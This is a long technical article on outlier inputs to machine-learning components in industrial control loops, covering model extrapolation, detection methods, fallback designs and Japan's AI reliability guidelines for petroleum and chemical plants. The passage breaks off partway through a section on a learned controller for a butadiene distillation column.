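# Outlier inputs to machine-learning components in industrial control: input rules, detection mechanisms and checks before deployment

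## What an outlier input is and why it endangers a learned component

Many factories, chemical plants and utilities use machine learning in their control systems. A learned component is software that works inside a larger system and gets its behaviour from a model fitted to data. It may estimate the purity of a product, warn that a pump is wearing out, or set a valve. Its training domain is the region of input values and combinations of values that the training data cover well. Engineers can measure the component's accuracy inside this domain. An outlier input is a run-time input that lies outside the conditions in the training data, and accuracy inside the training domain is poor evidence of how the component will respond to it.

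Statisticians use the word "outlier" a little differently. *Outlier Detection using AI* (Sikder and Batarseh, 2021) repeats a 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation so far from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. An outlier input need not raise that suspicion. A frosty morning is ordinary, but it is an outlier input for a component trained only on data from one summer.

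Outlier inputs also occur when nothing about the plant has changed. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, point out that chance alone will sometimes produce a value more extreme than anything in the training sample. If a sensor has supplied 999 independent training readings, the next one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding them all and the same chance of falling below them all. With 20 such sensors, independent of one another, about 4% of new sets of readings would contain at least one value outside its sensor's recorded range. Most of these values would be harmless, since they lie just outside that range.

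### The control loop and three places for a learned component

A sensor turns a physical quantity such as temperature, pressure or flow into a signal. An actuator, such as a valve, a pump motor or an electric heater, changes the process. A controller compares the measured value with the value the operators want (the set point) and adjusts the actuator to reduce the difference. The sensor then measures how the process responds, and the cycle repeats in what is called a control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, classes industrial control systems as operational technology, meaning programmable systems that detect or cause physical change. A wrong number in a control loop can therefore cause too much heat, pressure or flow.

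Learned components most often enter the loop as soft sensors, which estimate a quantity that is hard or expensive to measure, typically product quality, from quantities that are easy to measure. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) explains that a plant may take a laboratory sample only once per eight-hour shift or once a day, and the soft sensor supplies estimates in between. If it performs well for a trial period, engineers use it as the measuring device in a control loop. From then on, a bad estimate can steer the process for hours before a laboratory result reveals the error. Few publications report industrial use. Of the 534 that Lawrence and colleagues sorted by method, 414 used industrial data but only 13 reported industrial use, though companies may well leave applications unpublished.

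Other learned components warn of faults. One common design tracks a soft sensor's estimate over time and treats an unexpected change as a sign of a fault. *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems* (2019) describes how this design raises false alarms when the plant moves to another operating mode, because the move shifts the error of the estimate.

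A learned component can also choose settings. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of the process to predict the effects of possible settings and picks the best. That model can be a neural network fitted to historical data. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control the process by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. In both cases, an error goes straight to an actuator unless engineers have put a safeguard in between.

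### Four sources of outlier inputs

Faulty sensors are the most familiar source of outlier inputs. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) mentions pressure taps that plug through fouling or cold, and instruments calibrated for operating conditions the plant has since left. The process may be normal while the reading is false. Some failures are obvious because the value jumps, but a sensor that freezes at a normal value or drifts by a fraction of a degree a week is harder to notice.

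Data can also go wrong after a working sensor has produced them. The clocks in equipment from different vendors may be out of sync, so that software pairs a temperature from one moment with a flow from another. An intruder may also alter the values deliberately. This is the harder problem, because an attacker who knows the limits can stay inside them, so Sikder and Batarseh want detectors for critical infrastructure to be trained on concealed attacks too. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from French aerospace, rail and automotive engineers, lists the detection of out-of-domain inputs among its open challenges, whether those inputs come from failed data acquisition or intentional corruption.

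A third source is the impossible combination, in which each value is normal but the values cannot all be correct at once. For example, a flow meter shows a normal flow while the position sensor shows that the only valve in the line is shut. Physical rules such as a mass balance can expose many of these contradictions. But a combination missing from the training data may still be physically possible. Siang and colleagues retell an example from distillation, where returning more condensed liquid to the top of the column (the reflux) makes the top product purer. In records from a column under automatic control, high reflux goes with low purity, because both the controller and the operators raise the reflux whenever purity drops. When an operator switches the loop to manual control, the plant can produce pairs of reflux and purity values that are physically ordinary but absent from the records.

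An input can also be an outlier when every sensor reads correctly but the plant is in an unfamiliar state, for example because of a new raw material, a start-up after repairs, a heat exchanger that has slowly fouled, or a reaction beginning to run away. A component that chooses settings can cause such a state by steering the plant towards conditions where its model predicts good results but no data exist to correct the prediction.

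Software must not simply discard these readings, because operators and protective systems still need them even if the learned component has to stop using them. Suppose a reactor that normally runs at 100 °C reaches 118 °C. A filter that replaces this reading with the last normal one may protect the component from an input it cannot handle, but it also hides the first evidence of an upset from everything downstream.

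### How deleting outliers narrows the training domain

Engineers face the same choice earlier, when they prepare the training data. According to Lawrence and colleagues, the usual practice is to detect and delete samples with outliers, though this may not be theoretically rigorous. Deletion makes sense when the value is false, because a model fitted to a dead instrument's readings will reproduce a relation that does not exist. But deleting a sample whose outlying value is true removes part of the training domain.

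Siang and colleagues show how easily this happens. An engineer wants to remove shutdown periods from a history of feed rates and deletes every value below a threshold. This also deletes dips outside the shutdowns, which may be traces of process upsets. Siang and colleagues also advise engineers to discard points outside the normal operating range. That advice is consistent with the example only if "normal" includes every state in which the component will have to work. They do say that the right range depends on the operating mode and that plant staff should help set it.

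A popular statistical filter, the three-sigma rule, deletes any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. For example, a plant might spend 97% of its time around 100 °C and 3% around 130 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C in each mode. The combined record has a mean of 100.9 °C and a standard deviation of about 7.2 °C, which puts the upper limit near 122 °C. The rule then deletes roughly 94% of the records from the hotter mode, even though they are all correct. If the engineers clean the validation data in the same way, their accuracy figures will look better, but no test will cover the records they removed.

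Maintenance records can show whether an instrument was faulty on a given day, and shift logs can show whether the plant was in an abnormal state. An engineer who has both can delete false readings and keep true but rare ones.

### What common models do outside the training domain

How a model behaves outside the range of its training data depends on how it is built. A regression tree divides the input range at a series of thresholds and returns the average of the training values in each division. A random forest averages many such trees. Beyond the last threshold, the output stays constant however far the input goes. If the training temperatures end at 120 °C, inputs of 150 °C and 400 °C produce the same estimate. According to *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020), this averaging keeps a forest's extrapolated values close to the nearest training samples. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees*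 (2024) treats the inability to forecast beyond the training range as an important practical limitation of tree-based models.

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLU), which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network approximates a curve with short straight pieces, and the last piece continues beyond the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, fitted straight lines to the predictions of ReLU networks outside the training range. R² was above 0.99 in every case, meaning the predictions were almost perfectly linear. They often became linear close to the training data. The paper also proved that such a network extrapolates correctly if the true relation is linear and the training data extend in all directions. A plant that always runs near one operating point rarely provides such data.

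*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on the curve y = x² for x between −3 and 3 and examined up to x = 6. The slope at the edge of the data is about 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 that line gives 27, while the true value is 36. At x = 20 it would give 111, while the true value is 400. A network of sigmoid units, whose individual outputs level off for large inputs, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. All the networks had fitted the training range almost exactly. *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (2020) also reports close agreement inside the domain and large differences outside it, for three types of unit. An engineer therefore cannot use an accuracy test on data from inside the domain to predict which of these behaviours will occur.

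Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about straight-line extrapolation to networks that estimate a number with no bound on the output and no normalisation (steps that rescale the network's internal values). They also review results from other researchers, who found that the output of networks with very many inputs tends towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous, since a plausible middling value attracts less suspicion than an extreme one. That seems right for a control room, where an extreme value would trip a limit on the output.

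Simpler models have the same problem. A 2010 survey cited by Siang and colleagues found that over 90% of industrial soft sensors in Japan used linear methods, and a linear model always extends a straight line beyond its training data. Models derived from physical laws may stay accurate further from the data, because the laws still apply there.

The output gives no warning in any of these cases. A forest or an ordinary network returns a number in the same format and just as quickly whether the input is typical or absurd. Some methods, such as Gaussian process regression, which process engineers use, attach an uncertainty to each estimate. Another approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the 2020 study of outlying inputs, ensemble members diverged outside the training domain, as the method requires, but Rocha and colleagues found ensembles that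 were confident and wrong on distant inputs in one of their test problems.

### A thermocouple that fails low

A thermocouple has two wires of different metals joined at the tip, and this junction produces a small voltage that depends on temperature. Suppose one measures a furnace with a set point of 200 °C, and its wires touch inside a cable duct at 40 °C. The contact acts as a new junction, and the reading drops to about 40 °C. The controller computes a shortfall of 160 degrees and turns the heater fully on. The furnace gets hotter but the duct hardly changes, so the reading stays low and nothing in the control loop turns the heater off.

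Neither of the following examples involves a learned component. Omron states on its support page for one conventional temperature controller that a short-circuited thermocouple leaves the output on whenever the set point is above the temperature at the short, and that this model cannot report the input error. *Basic Troubleshooting*, a maker's manual, describes a similar sequence for a pinched thermocouple and calls the result "runaway heat".

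Engineers can foresee a conventional controller's response to an outlier better than a learned component's. A conventional heating controller applies more power when the reading is low and less when it is high, over the whole range of the instrument, so engineers can choose a safe direction of failure. Control and Instrumentation's *What is Thermocouple Burnout?* explains that they can configure an instrument to read either high or low when a thermocouple breaks, and that heating applications generally use the high setting because the controller then cuts the power. Engineers can also set rules for particular faults. The controller in *Basic Troubleshooting* has a default alarm for a heater that runs at 98% of full power or more without raising the temperature by 11 °C within five minutes.

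If a learned component controls the heater, the high setting may not protect the furnace, because a reading at the top of the scale, say 1,300 °C, is itself an outlier input. A random forest trained on records that stop at 220 °C would set the power it learned for 220 °C, which may be well above zero. A ReLU network continues the slope it had at the edge of its data, so the power may rise or fall as the reading rises.

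The number of inputs also matters. A soft sensor may combine the thermocouple with nine other signals and turn a false 40 °C into a reasonable-looking estimate of product quality. The controller downstream receives that estimate as a measurement, with nothing to indicate the short circuit. If the other nine signals dominate the estimate, the fault can also do less harm than in the conventional loop, but engineers would have to test for that.

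### Normal values in an abnormal combination

A limit on temperature alone catches a reading of 40 °C from a furnace at 200 °C, but limits on single values miss a bad combination of values that are each within their own limits.

Suppose a vessel's temperature in the training data has a mean of 100 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, and its pressure has a mean of 2.0 bar and a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. The two rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95. Three-sigma limits would be 85 to 115 °C and 1.7 to 2.3 bar. A reading of 108 °C and 1.85 bar is within both ranges.

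The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a reading lies from the mean while taking the correlation into account. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the reading, μ the vector of means and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and covariances of the variables. For two variables with correlation ρ this reduces to

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the deviations from the mean in units of standard deviation. For the reading above:

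- z₁ = (108 − 100) / 5 = 1.6
- z₂ = (1.85 − 2.0) / 0.1 = −1.5
- numerator: 1.6² − 2 × 0.95 × 1.6 × (−1.5) + (−1.5)² = 2.56 + 4.56 + 2.25 = 9.37
- denominator: 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975
- D² = 9.37 / 0.0975 ≈ 96.1

If the readings follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 99.9% of acceptable readings have a D² below −2 ln(0.001) ≈ 13.8. This reading's D² is about seven times that limit. If the pressure had been 2.15 bar, just as far from its mean but on the other side, D² would have been only 2.6.

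At 108 °C, the correlation implies a pressure of about 2.15 bar, and the remaining scatter around that figure has a standard deviation of only 0.031 bar. The measured 1.85 bar is nearly ten standard deviations below the expected pressure, which explains the size of the result.

The calculation assumes that the data form a single cluster with one mean and one correlation, so a plant with several operating modes needs a separate calculation for each. It also does not identify the cause of an outlier. The pressure sensor may read 0.3 bar low, someone may have altered the value, or the vessel may really have lost pressure.

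### Possible responses

Once a detector has flagged an input, the control system can respond in several ways:

- It can reject the reading, so that the learned component produces no new output for that cycle.
- It can hold the last acceptable value, which bridges a short gap but becomes less accurate as the process moves on.
- It can substitute another value, from a second sensor or from an estimate based on other measurements.
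- It can raise an alarm and leave an operator to find out whether the instrument or the plant is at fault.
- It can switch to a fallback, meaning a conventional controller, a fixed setting, a shutdown or an operator that takes over when the learned component is not to be trusted.

An outlier mechanism consists of a detector and a response. Equipment often combines several responses. Watlow's *Series D8 User's Guide* describes a controller that, when a thermocouple circuit breaks, raises an alarm, leaves automatic control, and sets the heater either to the average of its recent output or to a level the user chose beforehand. Delseny and colleagues describe a decision block that detects an error and switches from a neural controller to one that performs less well but offers higher assurance. They add that monitors for out-of-distribution inputs were still a research topic in 2021 and that their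 reliability was not guaranteed.

The right response depends on the source of the outlier. Holding the last value for a few seconds does little harm when a cable has a loose contact, but it does a lot of harm when a reaction is running away. A fallback helps only if it does not depend on the same bad input. In the furnace with the shorted thermocouple, switching from the learned component to a conventional controller that reads the same two wires would leave the heater fully on.

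## Japan's guidelines for AI in petroleum and chemical plants

Petroleum and chemical plants in Japan have ageing equipment and a shortage of safety staff. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare expect machine learning to help with both problems if plant owners can show that it works reliably. The three bodies work together to prevent disasters at petroleum complexes through the Liaison Council of Three Ministries. The council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) give plant owners and their suppliers a common procedure for assessing a learned component, with a checklist to fill in as they build it. Several checklist items concern outliers.

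Companies interviewed for the guidelines explained why they needed them. One plant owner said it would leave only non-critical facilities to AI, because nobody had assessed AI's reliability well enough, but added that those facilities may not need maintenance. A supplier said it had difficulty convincing plant owners that its product was reliable.

The first edition of the guidelines came out in November 2020 and the second in March 2021. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition clarified how the procedure fits with established risk analysis methods, such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a plant's design looking for dangerous deviations. It also added answers to common questions and seven practical examples, including applications at ENEOS and JSR.

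The guidelines do not relax any legal duty, but they have some legal significance. In 2020 the government revised a notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act to make clear that companies may use AI in safety inspections. The notification obliges them to take safety into account by referring to materials such as the guidelines.

### From quality in use to internal quality

The Council took the structure of its guidelines from the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2021) by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body. AIST's guideline, which first appeared in Japanese in June 2020, applies to any industry. The Council kept AIST's requirements unchanged and added advice for plants, but it dropped the fairness criterion because machine-learning components in plants assess equipment rather than people.

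The assessment descends through three tiers:

- Quality in use is what the whole system must achieve for the people who use it.
- External quality is what the learned component's output must achieve for that to happen.
- Internal quality covers the data, the model and the software from which developers build the component.

One of the Council's five model cases is a component that warns of abnormalities between 20 minutes and a few days ahead. The requirement for quality in use is that it correctly detect future abnormalities under varied plant conditions. The corresponding requirement for external quality is that it mistake as few abnormal states as possible for normal ones. Internal quality includes having training data that cover the whole range of normal operation. Operators also want few enough alarms that they can check each one. The Council classes missed abnormalities under "risk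 avoidance" and false alarms under "performance", and sets a separate level for each.

Internal quality has eight parts, two of which directly concern outlier inputs. Under "sufficiency of requirement analysis", developers identify the range of inputs the component will receive and the situations it will not handle. In effect, they decide how large the training domain has to be. Under "stability of the trained model", they check that the model's output for an input missing from the dataset is similar to its output for nearly identical data in the dataset.

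The stability requirement covers small differences between inputs and training records. If the records contain 118.0 °C and 118.4 °C, the component should not give a sharply different output at 118.2 °C. But the requirement sets no standard for the output when a reading is far from every record. The random forest that returns the same estimate for 150 °C and 400 °C could still meet the requirement.

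AIST published the second edition of its guideline in Japanese in July 2021, four months after the Council's, so the Council's checklist quotes the requirements of AIST's first edition. A plant owner who works from the checklist has to compare it with AIST's second edition to find out what has changed. A disclaimer in the English version, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), describes the document as non-binding in relation to laws and official guidelines.

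### Levels of risk avoidance

A learned component receives a risk-avoidance level of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. Level 1 corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the least strict of four grades for how dependably a safety function must work. The three lower levels apply to components with no SIL, for which the functional safety standards have no special requirements. AIST divided these components into three levels because machine learning does not yet have established quality controls like those for conventional software.

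Engineers first check whether the equipment needs a full SIL assessment under the functional safety standards. If it does not, for example because independent systems of proven reliability already keep the plant safe, they read the level from a table. They need to know how much harm a misjudgement could do and how much chance a person has to catch it:

| Worst harm from a misjudgement | Output acts directly | A person confirms the component's decision | The component only informs a person |
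|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury that needs medical attention, or direct damage of ¥10 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or direct damage below ¥10 million | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, but the people at risk can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
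| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where the table calls for a SIL assessment, engineers can carry one out or change the design, for example by having a person confirm each decision. If the assessment gives the learned component SIL 1, its risk-avoidance level is 1, and if it gives no SIL, the level is 0.2. If the result is SIL 2 or higher, the engineers must redesign the system, because the Liaison Council of Three Ministries prohibits giving a learned component a safety function of that grade. The council considered the risk too high in view of the international discussion as of March 2021, and said it would update the rule as that discussion developed.

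The prohibition makes sense because safety functions have to act in abnormal plant states, which are the most likely to produce outlier inputs. A SIL 1 function that acts only occasionally may fail, on average, on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the occasions when the plant needs it. A record of accurate outputs during normal operation is weak evidence of how often the function would fail on those occasions.

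Testing in abnormal states is the obvious remedy, but it takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than 1 time in 10, engineers need to test it on 29 independent abnormal cases without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. The upper limit for SIL 2 is 1 failure in 100, which takes 299 cases. The Council notes that plants have few records of abnormal events and suggests adding simulated ones. It also notes that the functional safety standard for software prescribes development techniques instead of a failure probability, so the figures for SIL 1 can serve only as a reference.

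The risk-avoidance level determines how strict developers must be about internal quality. Risk-avoidance levels 0.1, 0.2 and 1 require internal quality levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The performance level also sets a required internal quality level, and the stricter of the two applies.

The internal quality level affects which unusual combinations of inputs the data must cover. At level 1, developers need to cover only the combinations they have identified as risky. At level 2, they must in principle cover the important risk factors in pairs. For example, a plant with four feedstocks, three production loads and two seasons has 24 possible combinations. Twelve well-chosen combinations are enough to pair every feedstock with every load and to include each feedstock and each load in both seasons, so the other 12 can be missing from the data. At level 3, developers set the standard of coverage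 themselves according to the severity of the risk, and may require every combination of three factors.

### The external safety mechanism and the independent interlock

An external safety mechanism is conventional logic that runs in series or in parallel with the learned component, monitors its output, and limits or overrides it. For example, it can stop an output that leaves a permitted range or contradicts another system. The mechanism must operate at all times, and engineers must be able to use ordinary functional safety methods to show that it is safe. If it is software, they must take special care to keep it independent of the learned component.

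Such a mechanism lowers the risk-avoidance level by one step. For example, the table assigns level 0.2 to a component that recommends a reactor temperature to an operator, where a bad recommendation could injure someone. If conventional logic blocks every recommendation above a safe limit, the level falls to 0.1, and internal quality level 1 is enough. The developers then no longer have to cover risk factors in pairs, unless a firm performance requirement, such as one in the contract, keeps the component at internal quality level 2. The reduction is not available where the table requires a SIL assessment.

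Replacing the check with an output limit is reasonable when engineers can recognise a dangerous output by its value. A limit on the recommended temperature works whether a dangerous recommendation comes from a broken sensor, a new feedstock or a fault in the model. It works less well when the danger depends on the state of the plant. A recommendation of 180 °C may be safe at full coolant flow and dangerous at half flow, but a fixed limit of 200 °C allows it in both cases. If half flow at that load was also missing from the training data, the dropped check might have revealed the gap, and the fixed limit does not cover it. To cover it, the mechanism would have to measure the coolant flow and adjust its limit.

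An interlock is a safety-related system that is independent of the learned component and everything connected to it. For example, it may close a fuel valve when the furnace passes a fixed temperature, whatever the learned component has received or recommended. An interlock reduces the harm that a misjudgement can cause, so engineers can use a lower row of the table instead of taking one step off the level, but only if they can justify the interlock's reliability. If it prevents all injury and direct damage, the level can fall to 0.

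In the Council's model case of a machine-learning component that diagnoses wear months ahead, existing systems already detect imminent failures, and the component only helps to plan maintenance. The Council therefore sets no risk-avoidance requirement for it. The Council stresses that this follows from the example's assumptions and that similar projects need their own assessment.

The protection then depends on how independent the interlock is from the learned component. If both read the same shorted thermocouple, the interlock will also receive a falsely low furnace temperature. The Council's diagram shows a separate input for the interlock, but engineers would have to trace the wiring to confirm that the plant matches the diagram.

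The definition of an external safety mechanism refers to outputs, so it is unclear whether an outlier mechanism counts as one. A simple detector that blocks the component's output whenever an input passes a fixed limit might qualify if it can go through the same functional safety process, but a learned detector would not. The Council does not accept learned components as redundancy for one another, although it does allow a conventional system of confirmed reliability to back up a learned component.

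### What the checklist asks about outliers

The checklist combines AIST's requirements with the Council's questions for plants. Developers must meet each requirement or explain why it does not apply. They consult the Council's questions and answer them by recording the measures they took. Most of the questions about outliers are in the Council's part and apply at every level.

No. 18 covers outlier inputs most directly. In it, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries asks developers whether they have considered the need for "a mechanism to detect and eliminate inappropriate data" in the inputs during operation. The Council gives two examples of such data, outliers and data from a different population than the training data. Developers have to answer during the design stage, before they have a trained model. Asking then is useful because a detector may need extra sensors or a fallback controller,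 which cost less to include in the original design than to add later.

The word "eliminate" causes a difficulty, as the early-warning component shows. Its developers train it only on normal operation, and it treats anything outside the normal region as a sign of abnormality. A filter that removes unusual readings before they reach the component would therefore remove the signs it is meant to detect. The checklist has a column for advice on each of the five model cases, but all five are blank for No. 18.

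Other items concern the data that developers collect before operation. In No. 55, the Council asks whether developers have checked basic statistics such as the percentage of outliers and missing values, the mean, the variance and the covariance. These figures are easy to compute, but the percentage of outliers means little unless developers state how they identified them. The three-sigma rule, for example, would count accurate readings from a rare operating mode as outliers.

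In No. 80, the Council asks whether developers have removed or corrected outliers according to a policy on what to accept and what to eliminate. A written policy can require developers to check the maintenance records before they delete a reading. But the Council does not specify what the policy should contain, so the three-sigma rule would also satisfy No. 80.

Several of the Council's questions help prevent the loss of true but unusual readings. Because the state of a chemical plant changes constantly, the Council asks whether the data cover a wide range of operating states. It also asks how developers have handled unsteady periods such as start-up. It wants people with the right expertise to confirm that data labelled as normal came from normal operation, and it reminds developers that the data may look different just after maintenance.

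The items on test data are harder to reconcile with the aim of No. 18. In No. 57, the Council asks whether developers have checked the quality of the test data, particularly where the component is used to make safety judgments. Its examples of good quality are correct labels, a record of who assigned them and when and where the data originated, and data with no outliers or missing values. AIST's requirement No. 82 also mentions excluding outliers as a way to ensure the quality of the test data.

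This advice is sound for measuring accuracy inside the training domain, because a false reading in the test data would distort the result. But a test set without outliers cannot show how the component responds to one, or whether a detector detects it. To find out, developers need a second test set of outlier inputs: real sensor faults from the maintenance records, rare but true plant states, and readings altered on purpose. They should report the results for the two sets separately, since an average over both would depend mainly on how many outliers they included.

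The Council also has a rule of this kind for components that recommend operating settings. It tells developers to confirm that the plant's raw materials, such as the types of crude oil, stay within the range that the component's data were meant to cover. An operator can check this before a new tank comes into use, without a statistical detector.

### Blurred photographs of pipes

The Council's questions about data quality are easiest to follow in its model case of pipe inspection. Maintenance engineers check the outside of pipes for corrosion and often need scaffolding to reach high ones. In the model case, a camera, possibly on a drone, photographs the pipes instead. A machine-learning component sorts the photographs by whether they call for a visual inspection. An engineer looks at those that do and decides whether to visit the pipe.

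Because nobody looks at the second group, the Council places this component in the table's strictest column, where the output acts directly. The model case has no external safety mechanism and no independent system to prevent a leak. If the component misses corrosion in a blurred photograph, a weakened pipe can stay in service.

Developers can keep out blurred photographs by controlling how people take them. In No. 29, the Council asks whether developers have set rules that keep data quality constant, and for this case it suggests rules for photography. These might fix the distance to the pipe, the shutter speed, the hours of daylight and the highest wind speed for a drone flight. Such rules make the component's task easier because the photographs in operation resemble those in the training data. They also restrict when inspections can take place, so a plant on a windy coast may lose much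 of the benefit of drones, which is more frequent inspection of high pipes.

The alternative is to include blurred photographs in the training data, so that the model learns to judge them too. The plant can then accept photographs taken in poor conditions. In No. 30, the Council asks whether developers have considered that this may increase the system's complexity and uncertainty. Blur removes the fine texture that distinguishes rust from dirt or paint, and training cannot restore it. The model may also lose some accuracy on sharp photographs.

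The choice can be close. In an invented example, a plant photographs 10,000 pipes once each, and 500 of the photographs are blurred. If 2% of the pipes in each group need an inspection, 190 of those pipes are in sharp photographs and 10 are in blurred ones.

- A model trained only on sharp photographs misses 5% of the pipes in sharp photographs and 40% of those in blurred ones. It misses 9.5 + 4 = 13.5 pipes on average.
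- A model trained on both kinds misses 6% and 15%. It misses 11.4 + 1.5 = 12.9 pipes.
- If the plant retakes all the blurred photographs and uses the model trained on sharp ones, it misses 5% of 200, or 10 pipes, at the cost of 500 further photographs.

Training on blurred photographs greatly improves the model's results on them but slightly worsens its results on sharp photographs, which are far more numerous, so most of the gain is lost. If only 1% of the photographs were blurred, this model would miss more pipes in total than the model trained on sharp photographs. If 20% were blurred, it would be clearly better, and retaking all the blurred photographs would mean taking 2,000 more. Developers can measure these rates for their own plant before they choose.

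Blurred photographs can be retaken only if a person or a program detects them. A common measure of sharpness uses the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which are small in a blurred photograph. They are also small in a sharp photograph of a smooth, freshly painted pipe, so a limit on sharpness will sometimes reject a good photograph and sometimes accept a bad one. If the limit lets through 10% of the blurred photographs in the example, the expected number of missed pipes rises from 10 to about 10.4. When a second attempt is also blurred, the safe response is to send an engineer to look at the pipe, which takes labour but does not leave the decision to the model.

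The Council also mentions problems that do not depend on sharpness, such as snow that hides the surface of a pipe and differences in colour due to paint or anti-rust coatings. It points out that a photograph of an insulated pipe shows the condition of the insulation, not of the pipe. A sharp photograph of a snow-covered pipe passes every test for blur, but no training can enable a model to assess the surface under the snow, so developers need a rule about when to take photographs. A project can combine such a rule with wider training data, which are the better solution for paint colours because these can vary from pipe to pipe all year round.

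### What a completed checklist leaves open

A development team can answer No. 18 by recording that it considered an outlier mechanism and decided against one. If the team decides to include one, No. 18 does not require it to state how many outlier inputs the detector may miss, how many false alarms the operators can tolerate, or what happens after a detection. The team also doesn't have to check whether any detector could meet those figures with the available sensors and data. It could therefore truthfully answer "yes" and install a detector that misses most sensor faults.

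Engineers can also test the mechanism at other points in the procedure. Under AIST's requirement No. 38, developers who cannot collect enough training data for a particular case must record what to check individually in tests of the complete system. A rare plant state with few records is such a case, and the test could include the detector and the fallback. At internal quality level 3, developers must test the whole system with a focus on risky cases. But level 3 applies only to components with SIL 1, and most of the model cases from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries are meant to stay below SIL 1. The Council also describes a proof-of-concept stage, in which a team confirms that a new idea is feasible before full development. An engineer could try out the detector on recorded faults at that stage for little more than the cost of the analysis.

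The guidelines do not cover deliberate attacks. The Council calls them a priority for plants but leaves them to a separate examination, because they are not specific to machine learning. That is true of the intrusion, but its effect on a learned component is more specific, since an attacker can look for ordinary values that make the model give a bad output. A team that relies on the checklist alone may design a detector for accidental faults and never test it on false data made to look normal.

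The Council assesses each learned component individually and has no special provisions for cases where one component's output is another's input, as when a learned controller uses a soft sensor's estimate. Even if both components pass their assessments, an outlier input to the soft sensor can still cause the controller to act on a wrong estimate. To prevent this, the soft sensor would have to send a warning with its estimate, and the controller's developers would have to decide how the controller should respond.

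## Learned controllers in two chemical plants and in Google's data centres

Two of the seven practical examples that accompany Japan's plant-safety guidelines concern learned components that choose settings, and both components later controlled live equipment. ENEOS, an oil refiner, and Preferred Networks, a machine-learning company, built theirs for a unit that extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, which makes control equipment, worked with the chemical company JSR on a butadiene distillation column. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind used a learned component to control cooling in Google's data centres and later adapted the algorithm to two commercial buildings. The work on the buildings is the best documented, because the developers published the algorithm and many of the problems they had with it. Most performance figures for these systems come from the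 companies that built or used them.

### Nine valves at the Kawasaki refinery

*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the ENEOS design. The component receives a running record of flows, temperatures, pressures, liquid levels and fluid properties. Its model, fitted to historical data, predicts product properties and flows. The component then outputs the settings expected to give the best production and energy efficiency within a safe range. These settings go straight to the plant, which keeps its interlocks and safety valves.

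The first trial lasted two consecutive days, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI* (2021). Continuous operation began in January 2023. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023), the system makes predictions using data from 363 sensors, and the component monitors 13 key quantities while adjusting nine valves at once. The two companies claim better economy and efficiency than manual operation but give no figures and do not state how often the component changes the valves.

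In January 2024 the companies started a larger system on the refinery's crude oil distillation unit. According to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024), it monitors 24 key quantities and adjusts 13 valves. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an undated page still online in August 2026, gives the number of sensors as 930 and describes both systems as in regular operation.

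The Council's summary sets two requirements for risk avoidance in this case. The first limits the component's output to the safe operating range. The second is that the component must indicate whether the plant is inside its trained range and, if not, output the message "this is an unknown field". The developers must also keep down the miss rate, the rate at which the component treats an unknown state as a known one. These requirements are stricter than the guidelines' checklist, under which developers only have to consider whether they need a detector.

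The Council's summary gives no acceptable miss rate, limit on false alarms or detection method for this requirement. It also does not specify what happens after the message appears. The component could keep adjusting the nine valves until an operator intervenes, which would make the message only an alarm, or it could stop, and something else would have to take over the valves.

A detector of unfamiliar plant states may also be poor at detecting a single bad sensor. For example, a detector might standardise 363 independent, normally distributed readings and add up their squares. The sum would average 363 and stay below about 452 for 99.9% of acceptable sets of readings. One sensor would typically have to be about 9.5 standard deviations out for the sum to exceed that limit. A reading four standard deviations out, which a simple limit on that sensor would catch, adds only 16 to the sum. Real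 plant readings are correlated, and a detector that uses the correlations can do much better. Even so, engineers cannot assume that one overall measure of familiarity replaces checks on individual instruments.

### Two valves on a distillation column

The column at JSR's Yokkaichi plant separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves affect the liquid level and the use of waste heat and steam, and changes in the weather disturb the process. According to Yokogawa's undated company account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, neither the plant's distributed control system (the computers that run its ordinary control loops) nor its more advanced controllers could manage these valves well enough, so operators adjusted them by hand.

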